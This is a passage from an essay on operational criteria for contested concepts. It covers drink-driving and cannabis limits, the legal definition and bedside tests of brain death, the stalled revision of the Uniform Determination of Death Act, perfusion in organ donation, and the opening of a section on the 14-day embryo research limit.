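# Operational criteria for contested concepts: from brain death to AI law

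## What an operational criterion is and why institutions adopt one

Hospitals have to decide whether a patient on a ventilator is alive or dead. In some patients with severe brain injuries, the whole brain has permanently stopped working, but the ventilator keeps the lungs moving, the heart beats and the skin stays warm. Philosophers and theologians disagree about what death is, and doctors must decide whether to keep treating such a patient before that disagreement is settled. So hospitals use a condition that doctors can check at the bedside (in the United States, the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain) and act on the result.

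An operational criterion is a condition that officials can check and that settles how they treat a case. Institutions adopt such criteria without agreement on the nature of the things they stand for. Law and medicine use many of them. Courts have to decide whether a defendant acted with intent, and doctors have to decide whether a confused patient may refuse an operation, though nobody has a settled theory of intent or competence. The people who draft such criteria sometimes acknowledge this openly. *International guideline development for the determination of death* reports that the participants agreed on an "operational definition" of death based on measurable biomedical standards.

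### Concept, criterion and test

The most useful vocabulary here comes from the debate about death. In *On the definition and criterion of death*, Bernat, Culver and Gert (1981) distinguish a concept, its criterion and the tests for it. The concept, which they call the definition, is what a thing is. They define death as the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole. The criterion is the condition that shows the concept is present, and for death they propose the total and irreversible loss of functioning of the whole brain. A test is a procedure that checks the condition. For a patient on a ventilator, they accept only fully validated tests of brain function. In most other cases, they accept a doctor's finding that heartbeat and breathing have permanently stopped.

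A criterion is easy to confuse with a test. In a follow-up article, *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, Bernat, Culver and Gert complained that a US presidential commission had done this when its model statute made the loss of circulation and breathing a standard of death in its own right. Their counterexample is a man flattened by a steamroller. Anyone can see that he is dead without considering his brain, but nobody concludes that being flat is a standard of death. A standard (their word here for a criterion) has to be necessary and sufficient, so that all dead people meet it and no living people do. A test is only a way of finding out whether someone is dead, and it can be a good one even if it works only in the usual cases.

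According to *Saving the debate*, Bernat holds that a criterion of death should give necessary and sufficient conditions, be measurable, and be usable in a statute. These requirements can conflict, because the condition that best fits the concept may be impossible for doctors to measure.

The level at which a problem occurs also affects how to fix it. Training may help examiners who carry out a test badly, but it will not help if the criterion picks out the wrong patients, because the examiners are already doing what the rule requires. If two people disagree about the concept, more data about brains may not bring them any closer to agreement.

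### Does the procedure fix the meaning?

The problem disappears if a concept is nothing more than the procedure for applying it. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, said something close to this in 1927. Bridgman worked on extreme pressures, and existing gauges kept breaking down at the pressures his laboratory reached, so each new record required a new way of measuring. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, Bridgman concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are strictly two concepts, though scientists may keep one name for both as long as the results agree wherever both methods work.

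The main objection to operationalism, as others came to call the doctrine, is that it makes every measurement method automatically valid. If the method defines the concept, nobody can ask whether the method measures it well. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that each procedure would define its own concept, so concepts would multiply without end. In medicine, this would mean that two hospitals with different protocols were diagnosing different kinds of death. Bridgman later admitted that the 1927 slogan went too far when taken out of context.

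Psychologists kept a more modest version of Bridgman's view. In his studies of rats, Edward Tolman defined hunger as the time since the last feeding, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. Later psychologists of this school used such definitions as provisional tools, which they could check against whatever else they knew about the concept. Officials who apply an operational criterion are usually doing what Tolman did, and they need not accept Bridgman's view of meaning.

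The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's account of explication is a better model of what the drafter of a criterion does. Explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for a given purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap wanted the replacement to be exact, similar enough to the old concept to serve the intended uses, fruitful and, other things being equal, simple. Similarity may give way to the other requirements. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but biologists stopped doing so because a narrower concept of fish was more useful to them. A concept has no single correct explication, and several can coexist for different purposes.

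Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a more precise language shows there was nothing to solve. That reply is harder to accept in law than in science, because a legal definition can determine whether someone goes to prison. A family told that their relative is dead "for the purposes of the statute" may fairly say that this was not their question. Brun (2015) reserves the term "explication" for re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, and distinguishes it from making them more exact for purely practical reasons. Most legal criteria are of the second kind.

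### Agreement and cost

Institutions settle for limited agreement partly because their members can often agree on a result when they could never agree on the reasons. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes accept an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation of it, and leave fundamental principles alone. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Suppose one legislator thinks drunk driving is wrong because it is reckless, and another cares only about the number of people it kills. They can vote for the same blood alcohol limit without persuading each other. Sunstein regards such agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people who differ deeply to show each other respect.

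The remaining reason institutions adopt operational criteria is cost. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes the answer in advance ("no more than 50 miles an hour"), from a standard, which leaves judgement to whoever applies it ("a reasonable speed"). "Standard" has a different meaning in the debate about death. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice in economic terms. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answer beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person who wants to obey one must guess what a court will decide, and the court must work out the answer afterwards. A rule therefore tends to cost less overall when the same question comes up thousands of times.

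Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to behave as a rule requires when they can easily tell, before they act, how it applies to them. A rule whose application they cannot predict loses much of this advantage.

### From "drunk" to a number

Drink-driving law went through most of the forms that a criterion can take, and the US Supreme Court's *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) describes the history. In 1906 New Jersey made it illegal to drive while intoxicated, and other states followed, but the early laws set no numerical limit for intoxication. Prosecutors normally had to call witnesses to testify to signs such as slurred speech or poor balance. These signs were *evidence for an independent fact*, the driver's intoxication, and a jury could accept or reject that evidence.

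In the 1930s, committees of the American Medical Association and the National Safety Council concluded that a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15% or more could be presumed drunk. Indiana put that figure into law in 1939 as a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion that the law draws automatically but allows evidence to overturn. A driver at 0.16% could still try to show that the alcohol had had no effect. States later lowered the figure for the presumption to 0.10%, and then made driving at or above 0.10% an offence in itself, whatever the driver's condition. The number had become a *definition that creates the category*, because nobody is over the limit until a legislature has set one. The limit later fell to 0.08%.

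A criterion can also rest on a *legal fiction*, a statement that the law treats as true for some purpose even though the people using it know it is false or unproven. "Implied consent" comes close to one. Police need a driver's cooperation to test for alcohol, so New York in 1953, and eventually every state, made consent to a test a condition of driving on its roads. Danny Birchfield, whose car had ended up in a ditch in North Dakota in 2013, agreed to a roadside breath test but then refused a blood test, so he had not consented to the blood test in the ordinary sense of the word.

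What did the number improve? One gain was reliability, which is the extent to which different assessors reach the same result. Two police officers may disagree about whether speech is slurred. Federal standards require the breath machines that produce evidence for court to give accurate and reproducible readings at low and high concentrations alike. (Handheld roadside devices vary more, and many jurisdictions keep their readings out of trials.)

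Validity is the separate question of whether the result tracks the concept it is supposed to track. Lawmakers use blood alcohol as a measurable proxy for impaired driving, which is what they care about. Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, tested how good a proxy it is. Over 20 months in Virginia Beach, they took samples from more than 3,000 drivers at crash scenes. One week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same hour to recruit comparison drivers, 6,000 in all. After adjustment for age and gender, drivers at 0.05% were 2.07 times as likely to crash as drivers with no alcohol, and drivers at 0.08% were 3.93 times as likely. About two thirds of these crashes caused only property damage. Earlier research found a much stronger link for fatal crashes, with an odds ratio of 13 at 0.08%.

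So the proxy is a good one, but the risk climbs steadily above the lowest levels, with no jump at 0.08%, and a legislature has to set the limit somewhere. A driver at 0.07% is within the limit but has two to four times the normal risk. The limit is therefore under-inclusive, because it misses cases within its purpose. It is also over-inclusive, catching cases outside its purpose, if some practised drinkers drive perfectly well at 0.09%. Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. The *Prevent Impaired Driving Advocacy Toolkit* (2026), from the American motoring organisation AAA, still lists a 0.05% limit among the measures AAA wants states to adopt.

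### The same device for cannabis

When states began to legalise cannabis, several copied the method by setting limits for THC, its main psychoactive compound, in nanograms per millilitre of blood. *DUID and Medical Marijuana*, by the pro-legalisation Marijuana Policy Project, lists a limit of one nanogram in Pennsylvania and five in Montana and Washington. Colorado's rule is weaker, since a jury may infer impairment at five nanograms but does not have to. Other states have zero-tolerance laws, which prohibit driving with any detectable THC.

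Alcohol is usually undetectable a day or two after the last drink, but THC can remain measurable for up to 30 days, even though the effects of smoking it typically last three to five hours. In *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes and Blood Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol*, Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2025) asked 190 regular users to abstain for at least 48 hours, then took blood and put them in a driving simulator. They found that 43% had at least 0.5 nanograms of THC, the lowest level the laboratory could quantify and therefore a breach of zero tolerance. 24% were at or above the two-nanogram limit, and 5.3% were at or above the five-nanogram limit. Participants above each limit did not drive measurably worse than those below it. One woman, who said she had not used cannabis for two and a half days, had 16.2 nanograms in her blood, more than three times Washington's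 limit, and drove slightly better than the average participant.

This evidence is limited because participants reported their own abstinence, although a saliva screen excluded people with signs of recent use. Also, only ten participants were over five nanograms, too few to rule out a modest difference in driving. But *Driving by frequent cannabis users 'the morning after' last use of smoked cannabis* reports a similar result from a separate experiment. It compared 65 frequent users, 12 to 15 hours after they had last smoked, with 65 non-users, and the users kept their lane at least as well.

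Driving while high is still unsafe. *Cannabis, cannabinoids and health*, a review, puts the increase in accident risk after recent use at between 1.25 and 1.97 times. Lacey and colleagues found no increase after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and alcohol, but they recorded only whether THC was present, which would put the woman with 16.2 nanograms in the same group as someone who had just finished a joint. Measuring the amount of THC is also a poor way to tell such people apart, because heavy users may develop tolerance and swallowed cannabis acts on a different timetable from smoked. Blood levels also drop very fast at first. The same woman peaked at 135 nanograms 14 minutes after she began smoking in the laboratory and was back at 16.5 within five hours. An occasional user who starts from nothing could well be impaired at the roadside but under the limit by the time somebody takes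 blood. A good laboratory can measure the THC in a sample reliably, but the result has little validity as a measure of impairment, because a limit can catch unimpaired drivers and miss impaired ones.

### Goodhart's law and backfire

A valid measure can also lose its validity once it becomes a target, because people work on improving the measure instead of what it is meant to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, a school judged on test results can raise them by drilling pupils for the test, which makes the results a less accurate measure of what the pupils know.

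Blood alcohol is unusually hard to game, because drivers can lower it only by drinking less or waiting, and the legislature wanted them to do both. But drivers can refuse the test, as more than a fifth of American drivers asked by police to take one did in 2011. The authorities therefore get readings only from drivers who agree to be tested. This is not quite Goodhart's law, since a reading still means what it meant before.

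A criterion backfires when applying it correctly defeats the purpose for which the institution adopted it. A faulty breath machine is not an example, because the fault lies in the application. Over-inclusion is not enough either. A THC limit that convicts some sober drivers is unjust to them, but it may still keep impaired drivers off the road. The limit would backfire if it removed the reason to avoid smoking before driving. Someone who uses cannabis daily, and who will be over two nanograms on Monday morning whether or not they smoke at breakfast, gains nothing under the limit by waiting until the evening to smoke. This effect is a possibility rather than a finding, but it follows from Kaplow's point about rules that people cannot apply to themselves in advance.

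Something of the kind did happen with alcohol. Many states set heavier penalties for very high readings. In North Dakota, a driver at 0.16% or more must spend at least two days in jail. The drivers with the most alcohol in their blood had the strongest reason to refuse the test where refusal carried a lighter penalty. The Supreme Court observed that the new penalties threatened to undermine the implied-consent laws on which testing depends. Some states responded by making refusal itself a crime. Minnesota did so in 1989, and the Court thought this might partly explain why the state's refusal rate fell from 24% in 1988 to 12% by 2011.

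## Brain death: a legal definition and the tests that do not quite match it

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors had little reason to ask whether a patient with a dead brain and a beating heart was alive, because no patient stayed in that state for more than a few minutes. Breathing depends on signals from the brainstem, the stalk that connects the brain to the spinal cord. The heart has its own pacemaker and can beat without the brain, but only while it gets oxygen. When the brain failed first, breathing stopped and the heart soon stopped too, and when the heart failed first, the brain failed too.

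Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals in the 1950s, interrupted this sequence. In a typical case, a head injury, stroke or cardiac arrest makes the brain swell until the pressure inside the skull exceeds the pressure of the incoming blood. Blood stops reaching the brain and its cells die, while the ventilator keeps the rest of the body supplied with oxygen. In 1959 two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 such patients and called their condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, but did not say that the patients were dead.

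### The Harvard committee and the uniform act

In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion of death. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, gave two practical reasons. Patients in irreversible coma were a burden on their families and hospitals and occupied beds that others needed, and outdated criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Surgeons in Cape Town had carried out the first human heart transplant in December 1967. An earlier draft of the report had been blunter about organs, and the dean of the medical school objected that it sounded as if the committee wanted to redefine death to get more of them.

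The committee described a patient who responds to nothing, has no reflexes and makes no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. It also wanted a flat electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and a repeat of all the tests a day later. Doctors were to declare death before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be disconnecting someone the law still regarded as alive. The committee supplied a criterion and tests for death but said very little about the concept itself, or why such a patient should count as dead.

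States began to write brain death into law in 1970, each in its own words. To make these laws consistent, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA) in 1980. A presidential commission on medical ethics helped draft it and published the case for it in 1981. Under the act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Bernat (2023) explains in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* that the presidential commission wanted two criteria to reassure doctors that they could keep determining death in the usual way whenever no ventilator was involved.

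The act leaves the tests to the medical profession by requiring doctors to follow "accepted medical standards". According to *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2019), the presidential commission rejected an older phrase, "reasonable medical standards", because it was unclear whose idea of reasonableness counted. The new phrase is similarly unclear, because the act does not specify who must accept the standards.

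### How doctors determine brain death

The American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies issued the current US guideline in 2023. Determining brain death in an adult involves four stages.

Before testing for brain death, doctors must know what injured the brain, and a scan must show damage severe enough to explain the patient's condition. They must also rule out anything that could imitate brain death. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) lists sedatives, muscle-blocking drugs, severe chemical or hormonal disturbances and hypothermia. The patient's core temperature has to be at least 36°C, and after a cardiac arrest doctors wait at least 24 hours. Alcohol also depresses the brain. Under the academy's 2010 guideline, an examination could reasonably go ahead if the patient's blood alcohol was below 0.08%, a threshold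 borrowed from the legal limit for driving.

The patient must be in a coma, which means they do not open their eyes or respond to sound, light or touch. Doctors press hard on places such as the ridge above the eye and the nail beds. Any response that involves the brain rules out brain death. A limb may still jerk, because the spinal cord can produce some movements without the brain, so the examiner has to know how to distinguish these from movements that involve the brain.

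Doctors test several reflexes, each of which runs through a particular part of the brainstem. They shine a light into the pupils, touch the cornea, and turn the head to see whether the eyes move against the turn. They run ice water into each ear, which would make the eyes drift if the brainstem were working. They also touch the back of the throat and pass a suction tube into the airway to check for gagging and coughing. All these reflexes must be absent.

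The apnea test checks whether a patient tries to breathe when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Rising carbon dioxide is the body's main stimulus to breathe, and the lowest part of the brainstem responds to it. Doctors give the patient pure oxygen, bring carbon dioxide to a normal level (35 to 45 millimetres of mercury) and disconnect the ventilator. Oxygen still reaches the lungs through a tube, but nothing removes the carbon dioxide. The doctors watch the chest and abdomen for movement, usually for about ten minutes, then take blood. The result supports brain death if the patient has made no effort to breathe even though carbon dioxide has reached at least 60, has risen by at least 20, and has made the blood acidic (a pH below 7.30). Doctors stop the test if the patient takes a breath, or if blood pressure or oxygen falls too far.

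If clinicians cannot complete part of the examination, they may use an additional test, such as a scan of blood flow to the brain. One full examination is enough for an adult, but children need two, at least 12 hours apart.

This procedure is less reliable in practice than it looks, even though most of it consists of specified actions and numbers. Fitzsimmons and colleagues cite research in which doctors skipped or misread required steps, and they note that only Florida, New Jersey and Virginia require a specialist in neurology or critical care to make the declaration.

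### What the tests leave out

Even a perfectly conducted examination does not test the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. A patient without vasopressin passes litres of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. If every function of the brain had stopped, every brain-dead patient would develop this condition. Bernat reports that up to half of the patients who meet the academy's criteria keep enough hypothalamic function to prevent it. One likely explanation is that the pituitary gland and the nearby hypothalamus get much of their blood from vessels outside the skull, which the swelling does not squeeze shut.

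The presidential commission accepted that scattered cells might remain active after death, and it distinguished their activity from the functions of the brain, which a doctor can observe in a neurological examination. But the regulation of the body's water is hard to treat as the activity of scattered cells, and Bernat, a leading defender of brain death, accepts that patients whose brains still regulate it do not meet the statute's wording. The academy says that this remaining function is inconsequential, and in 2023 it reaffirmed that doctors may declare death despite it.

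So a doctor can follow the accepted standards exactly and declare a patient dead who is still alive on a plain reading of the act. The act requires that all brain functions have stopped and that doctors follow those standards, but the two requirements conflict for these patients.

The word "irreversible" causes a similar difficulty. Loss of a function is irreversible if nobody could restore it, and permanent if it will not return on its own and nobody will try to restore it. When a patient who has refused resuscitation dies on an ordinary ward, doctors establish only that the loss is permanent. To prove it irreversible, they would have to attempt the resuscitation the patient refused. Alexander Capron, who directed the presidential commission's staff, told Bernat that they had used the words interchangeably and meant "permanent". The 2023 guideline uses "permanent", but "irreversible" remains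 in the statutes.

These gaps have mattered in court. In 2015 the Nevada Supreme Court heard the case of Aden Hailu, a student who never woke up after an operation. She met the academy's criteria, but her EEGs had shown electrical activity. The Harvard committee had asked for a flat EEG and the academy did not, so the court sent the case back for evidence on which set of criteria was the accepted standard. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* points out that the chair of the Harvard committee had since reported that its members did not feel strongly about the EEG. Hailu's heart stopped before the lower court could decide. In 2017 Nevada wrote the academy's guidelines into its statute.

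The British criterion avoids the problem about hormones by requiring only the permanent loss of brainstem function, on the ground that consciousness and breathing both depend on the brainstem. British bedside tests are similar to the American ones, and the two approaches agree in nearly every case. They differ when a stroke or injury destroys the brainstem but spares the hemispheres above it. Such a patient is dead under the British criterion, although part of the brain may still have a blood supply and show electrical activity. The British criterion fits its tests better than the American one does, but it requires people to accept that activity in the hemispheres can continue after death.

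### Jahi McMath

The best-known dispute over the American criterion began on 9 December 2013, when Jahi McMath, aged 13, had an operation for sleep apnoea at a children's hospital in Oakland, California. She bled heavily afterwards and her heart stopped. On 12 December doctors declared her brain dead. Her mother, Nailah Winkfield, saw a warm child with a heartbeat and went to court to keep her on the ventilator. The judge appointed an independent specialist from Stanford, who examined McMath and agreed with the hospital. The county issued a death certificate.

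In January 2014 the hospital released her, still on a ventilator, and the family took her to New Jersey. A 1991 law there, passed largely in response to lobbying by the Orthodox Jewish community, bars doctors from declaring brain death if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. They must wait until circulation and breathing stop before declaring death. New Jersey therefore treated McMath as alive, although she was legally dead in California. She spent most of the next four years in a New Jersey apartment, on a ventilator and with nurses caring for her.

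During that time she went through puberty, which normally requires a working hypothalamus. An MRI scan nine months after the declaration showed severe damage, but also large areas of the brain that were structurally intact, which would be surprising if they had received no blood since 2013. Alan Shewmon, a neurologist and critic of brain death, studied videos the family had recorded and concluded that she sometimes moved a hand or foot when her mother asked her to. The family's malpractice suit depended partly on whether she was alive, because a living child could claim the cost of lifelong care. In 2017 a California judge ruled that the earlier finding of death did not settle the matter and that a jury could consider the new evidence. McMath died in June 2018 of bleeding related to liver failure, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

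The claim that she could follow instructions rests on videos that her family made and selected, and nobody repeated the full brain death examination, including the apnea test, to check it. Her puberty and MRI scan are stronger evidence. They suggest that at least one function of her brain continued, in which case she did not meet the wording of California's statute, whether or not she was ever conscious. Shewmon's unconfirmed hypothesis is that blood flow had dropped to a level too low for the brain to work but high enough to keep some of it alive, a state that the bedside tests cannot distinguish from brain death. Fitzsimmons and colleagues cite the law professor Thaddeus Pope, who holds that the doctors in Oakland followed the standards correctly but that the standards were inadequate.

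Other families learned from the case. Several in Philadelphia have since tried to move relatives across the river to New Jersey.

### Is a brain-dead patient dead?

Bernat defends the criterion on biological grounds, using the idea of the organism as a whole. The parts of an organism interact to produce functions that no part has alone, and these functions stop when the brain stops working. A ventilator can keep a kidney or a heart alive after that point, just as a machine can keep a kidney alive in a transplant centre. On this view, brain death was always death, but before ventilators nobody needed to examine the brain to recognise it.

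The difficulty is that brain-dead bodies can still heal wounds, fight infections and digest food, and some pregnant women have carried a fetus for weeks after the diagnosis. In 1998 Shewmon published a survey of about 175 cases in which the heart kept beating for at least a week. In one case it kept beating for more than 14 years, and the patient's body grew up during that time, so it is hard to describe that body as a collection of separate organs.

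In a 2008 report responding to this evidence, most members of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, gave up the claim that the brain holds the body together and defended the criterion on other grounds. They argued that a living organism has to act on its surroundings to get what it needs, and that some inner drive makes it do so. Breathing is the basic example. On this view, a paralysed patient on a ventilator is alive because he is conscious, and a patient in a vegetative state is alive because he breathes. A brain-dead patient has permanently lost the capacity for both consciousness and breathing. This account fits what doctors test at the bedside better than the statute does. But the Council never fully explained why breathing counts as the essential work of an organism when healing and growth do not, and a critic may suspect that it settled on the criterion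 before finding a justification for it.

Seema Shah, Robert Truog and Franklin Miller think that the critics are right about the biology but that doctors should mostly continue their current practice. In *Death and legal fictions* (2011) they compare brain death to legal blindness. Someone who is legally blind may be able to see a little, but the law treats them as blind because they need the same help. Similarly, a brain-dead patient is not biologically dead, but doctors may treat them as dead because they can no longer benefit from treatment or be harmed by losing their organs. On this view, the patient's condition and valid consent together justify taking the organs. Shah, Truog and Miller would ideally like the law to say this. Failing that, they want officials to admit that the definition is a fiction.

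This position explains why the criterion has worked so well in practice despite decades of unresolved argument about what it means. But a legal fiction is usually harmless because nobody believes it, whereas most families believe doctors who tell them that the patient has died. Admitting the fiction would also undermine the *dead donor rule*, which says that surgeons may take vital organs only from people who are already dead. Many people agree to donate because they trust that rule.

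The philosopher Robert Veatch and the physician Lainie Friedman Ross argue instead that if science cannot settle which losses amount to death, the choice depends on values, and a state that lets people refuse treatment should also let them choose their own criterion of death. Bernat replies that this would cause chaos in intensive care units. New Jersey provides some evidence against him. Its law has allowed a limited choice since 1991, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe requests for exemption as rare. But Veatch wanted to go further than New Jersey and let people choose a definition based on the loss of consciousness alone, under which a doctor might have to declare death in a patient who was breathing without help.

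### What four decades of use achieved

Doctors use neurological criteria to declare only about 2% of deaths in American hospitals, but those deaths are an important source of organs for transplant. A brain-dead donor's heart keeps beating until the operation, so the organs stay in good condition. For decades nearly all organs from dead donors came from such patients. Today about half of all donors donate after circulatory death, according to AOPO, the American association of organ procurement organisations, which leaves roughly half who donate after brain death. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die each day because there are too few.

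The criterion also lets hospitals end treatment that can do nothing for the patient. Sometimes the family wants this and the hospital resists. In 2014 a Texas hospital kept a pregnant, brain-dead woman, Marlise Muñoz, on a ventilator against her husband's wishes, because a state law prohibited withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from pregnant patients. The court held that treatment could not sustain the life of someone already dead. Every American state and most countries with intensive care units now accept neurological criteria in some form.

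However, families have brought dozens of lawsuits, and the academy acknowledged two false positives in 2023. The true number is hard to know because doctors usually disconnect the ventilator after declaring death, so a patient who might have recovered some function seldom gets the chance. This weakens the argument that errors must be rare because few recoveries are known. Even so, errors would have to be far more common than anything yet reported to outweigh the benefit of the organs that depend on the criterion, unless one believes, as some religious critics do, that every brain-dead donor is alive and that the surgeon kills them. The gap between the statute and the tests also gives families a sound legal argument against a diagnosis that doctors regard as routine.

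### Why the revision stopped

Legislators could close that gap by rewriting the law to name the brain functions that matter and leave out hormone regulation. Doctors could instead make the tests stricter, for example by requiring a scan to show that no blood reaches the brain. Fitzsimmons and colleagues want to keep the legal standard and improve the testing. Bernat points out that there is little evidence on how accurate such scans are, and that requiring them would significantly reduce the number of brain-dead donors.

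The Uniform Law Commission began work on a new version of the act in 2021, and its committees generally favoured changing the law. Its discussion draft, the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), printed the old definition next to a new one. Under the new wording, a person would be dead after permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. These criteria almost exactly match what doctors check, and they do not include loss of hypothalamic function. Optional clauses would have required hospitals to make a reasonable effort to notify families before an evaluation, and to respect a patient's objection to brain death if someone raised it before the evaluation began. A state could have picked either definition and any of the optional clauses, so the draft gave up much of the uniformity that the act was meant to provide.

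The Commission suspended the project in late September 2023. The neurologist Ariane Lewis, who had observed the drafting, reviewed comments from 41 organisations. NYU Langone Health, where she works, reports that 34 favoured revising the law but wanted incompatible changes. Medical societies wanted the law to follow their guidelines. Patient advocacy groups wanted doctors to get the family's consent before disconnecting a ventilator, which the medical societies opposed, and some religious and advocacy groups wanted to drop the brain criterion. Legislatures in 50 states would have had to pass any revision, and a few commissioners had warned that reopening a successful law might cause more discord than leaving it alone.

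The old wording had been what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. People who believed that death requires the loss of the entire brain could accept "all functions", while doctors could rely on "accepted medical standards" and keep using their own tests. By 2023 both sides knew that clearer language would force one of them to give way, so the ambiguous text stayed in force.

### A lawsuit to prevent the test

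A question that the failed draft addressed came up in Texas in 2026. On Memorial Day, two-year-old Annelise Camp nearly drowned in a hotel pool. Doctors at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston put her on a ventilator and advised testing for brain death. *Houston family seeks more time for toddler hospitalized after Memorial Day drowning* (Belger, 2026) reports that her parents obtained a temporary restraining order as the test approached. Families usually sue after a declaration of brain death. *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, 2026) describes how this family sued earlier, to prevent the test.

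Their strategy made sense, because a patient is legally alive until the examination is complete. Once doctors in Texas declare a patient brain dead, the hospital may withdraw life support. But the statute does not settle whether the family can refuse the examination. Most states have not addressed this, and courts disagree. Courts in Virginia and Nevada held that doctors do not need consent, while courts in Montana and Kansas held that they need it for the apnea test. Doctors who oppose a consent requirement argue that it would let families stop them from determining whether a patient is alive. Truog and the physician Robert Tasker reply that the apnea test is a medical procedure with no benefit to the patient, and that the rise in carbon dioxide it causes can further injure a damaged brain.

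A judge granted the Camps a temporary injunction. The parents wanted their daughter transferred. ABC13's *2-year-old who drowned on Memorial Day in Texas, leading to legal dispute* (2026) reports that the hospital asked 36 other hospitals and 35 refused. The last one would not consider her without a brain death test. The family moved her to a hospital in Louisiana, where staff removed her breathing tube in early August and she died quickly. Her parents did not explain the decision. The injunction gave them about two months but did not settle whether Texas families have a right to refuse testing. Like the drivers who refuse a breath test, the parents found that a criterion has no effect on a case until somebody carries out the test.

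### Restarting a donor's circulation

The other half of the UDDA, the circulatory criterion, caused few arguments until surgeons found a way to restore circulation after death. In donation after circulatory death, a family decides to withdraw life support from a patient with no hope of a meaningful recovery. After the heart stops, the treating doctors wait, usually for five minutes, and then declare death. The organs then deteriorate quickly. In *normothermic regional perfusion* (NRP), surgeons slow the damage by connecting the body to a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs while they are still in place. One version supplies only the abdomen, while the other also supplies the chest, and the heart normally starts to beat again. Observational studies strongly suggest that NRP is better than rapid removal, according to *Organ procurement organizations should develop policy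 regarding surrogate consent*.

In both versions, surgeons block the vessels that lead to the brain, because blood flow there might revive some of its function in a person whom doctors declared dead minutes earlier.

Ross, who advocates choice in definitions of death, argues that the procedure still breaks the dead donor rule. In an interview for NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), she said that circulatory death means nobody is going to try to restore the circulation, and NRP restores it. Defenders can answer that the circulation that matters is the one to the brain, which never resumes. Whether that answer works depends on whether the end of circulation is a test for death or a criterion in its own right. Bernat, Culver and Gert's complaint about the act's two criteria concerned this distinction, which seemed mostly theoretical in the early 1980s.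 If the end of circulation is merely a test, as they wanted, the NRP donor stays dead, because the pump does nothing for the brain. But the act that the states adopted makes it a criterion, and in an NRP donor the loss of circulation is neither irreversible nor, once the pump starts, permanent. Ross therefore has the stronger argument under the law as written.

Attempts to keep blood out of the brain have also sometimes failed. In November 2025, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), warned its members about this. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) confirmed reports that blood had reached donors' brains because of a failed clamp, unusual anatomy or small connecting vessels. It called these events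 extremely rare. There was no national standard for NRP at the time.

The network's president, John Magee, sent members revised advice on 13 May 2026. The official text, OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, recommends the following:

- Surgeons should block the vessels to the brain, then cut them above the block and let them drain, before they start the pump. Any blood that gets past the block then runs out instead of building up pressure in the head.
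- Staff must not give paralysing drugs, which could hide a breath or a movement.
- Staff must record when the last vessel was cut, and report any sign that blood has reached the brain.
- If a donor shows signs of life, the team must return the donor to the doctors who were treating them.

Magee noted that these were strong recommendations and not yet formal policy. The last is remarkable, since those doctors have already declared the donor dead. A workgroup drafting the policy discussed it in June. The minutes, OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), record a disagreement over whether a diaphragm movement means that blood has reached the brain or could be a spinal reflex. The members agreed that the surgical team should pause while the clinical team reassesses the patient, rather than decide for itself. Some also doubted whether people who registered as donors when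 getting a driving licence had agreed to a procedure with this risk.

The network's board approved the first phase of a national policy on 6 November 2026, with effect from 6 December. According to NPR, surgeons must cut the vessels as well as clamp them, and the policy advises against paralysing drugs. Magee had promised in his letter that any proposal would go out for public comment before a vote, but the board adopted this phase as an emergency measure without waiting for comments. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported signs of life to HRSA, objects to that decision. She also doubts that the policy adds much protection, because critics say most surgeons were already cutting the vessels. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, calls the cut a second safeguard and says that NRP is safe if surgeons do it properly. The cut should make accidents less likely, especially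 with teams that had relied on clamps alone, but it does not address Ross's objection, which applies even when the procedure goes as planned.

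## The 14-day limit on human embryo research

The law on embryo research deals with the beginning of life. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors mix eggs and sperm in a dish. The treatment often leaves spare embryos, and scientists wanted to study them to improve IVF and find out why so many pregnancies fail. Some people thought this was as wrong as experimenting on a child, while others thought an embryo a few days old was a cluster of cells with no claim to protection.

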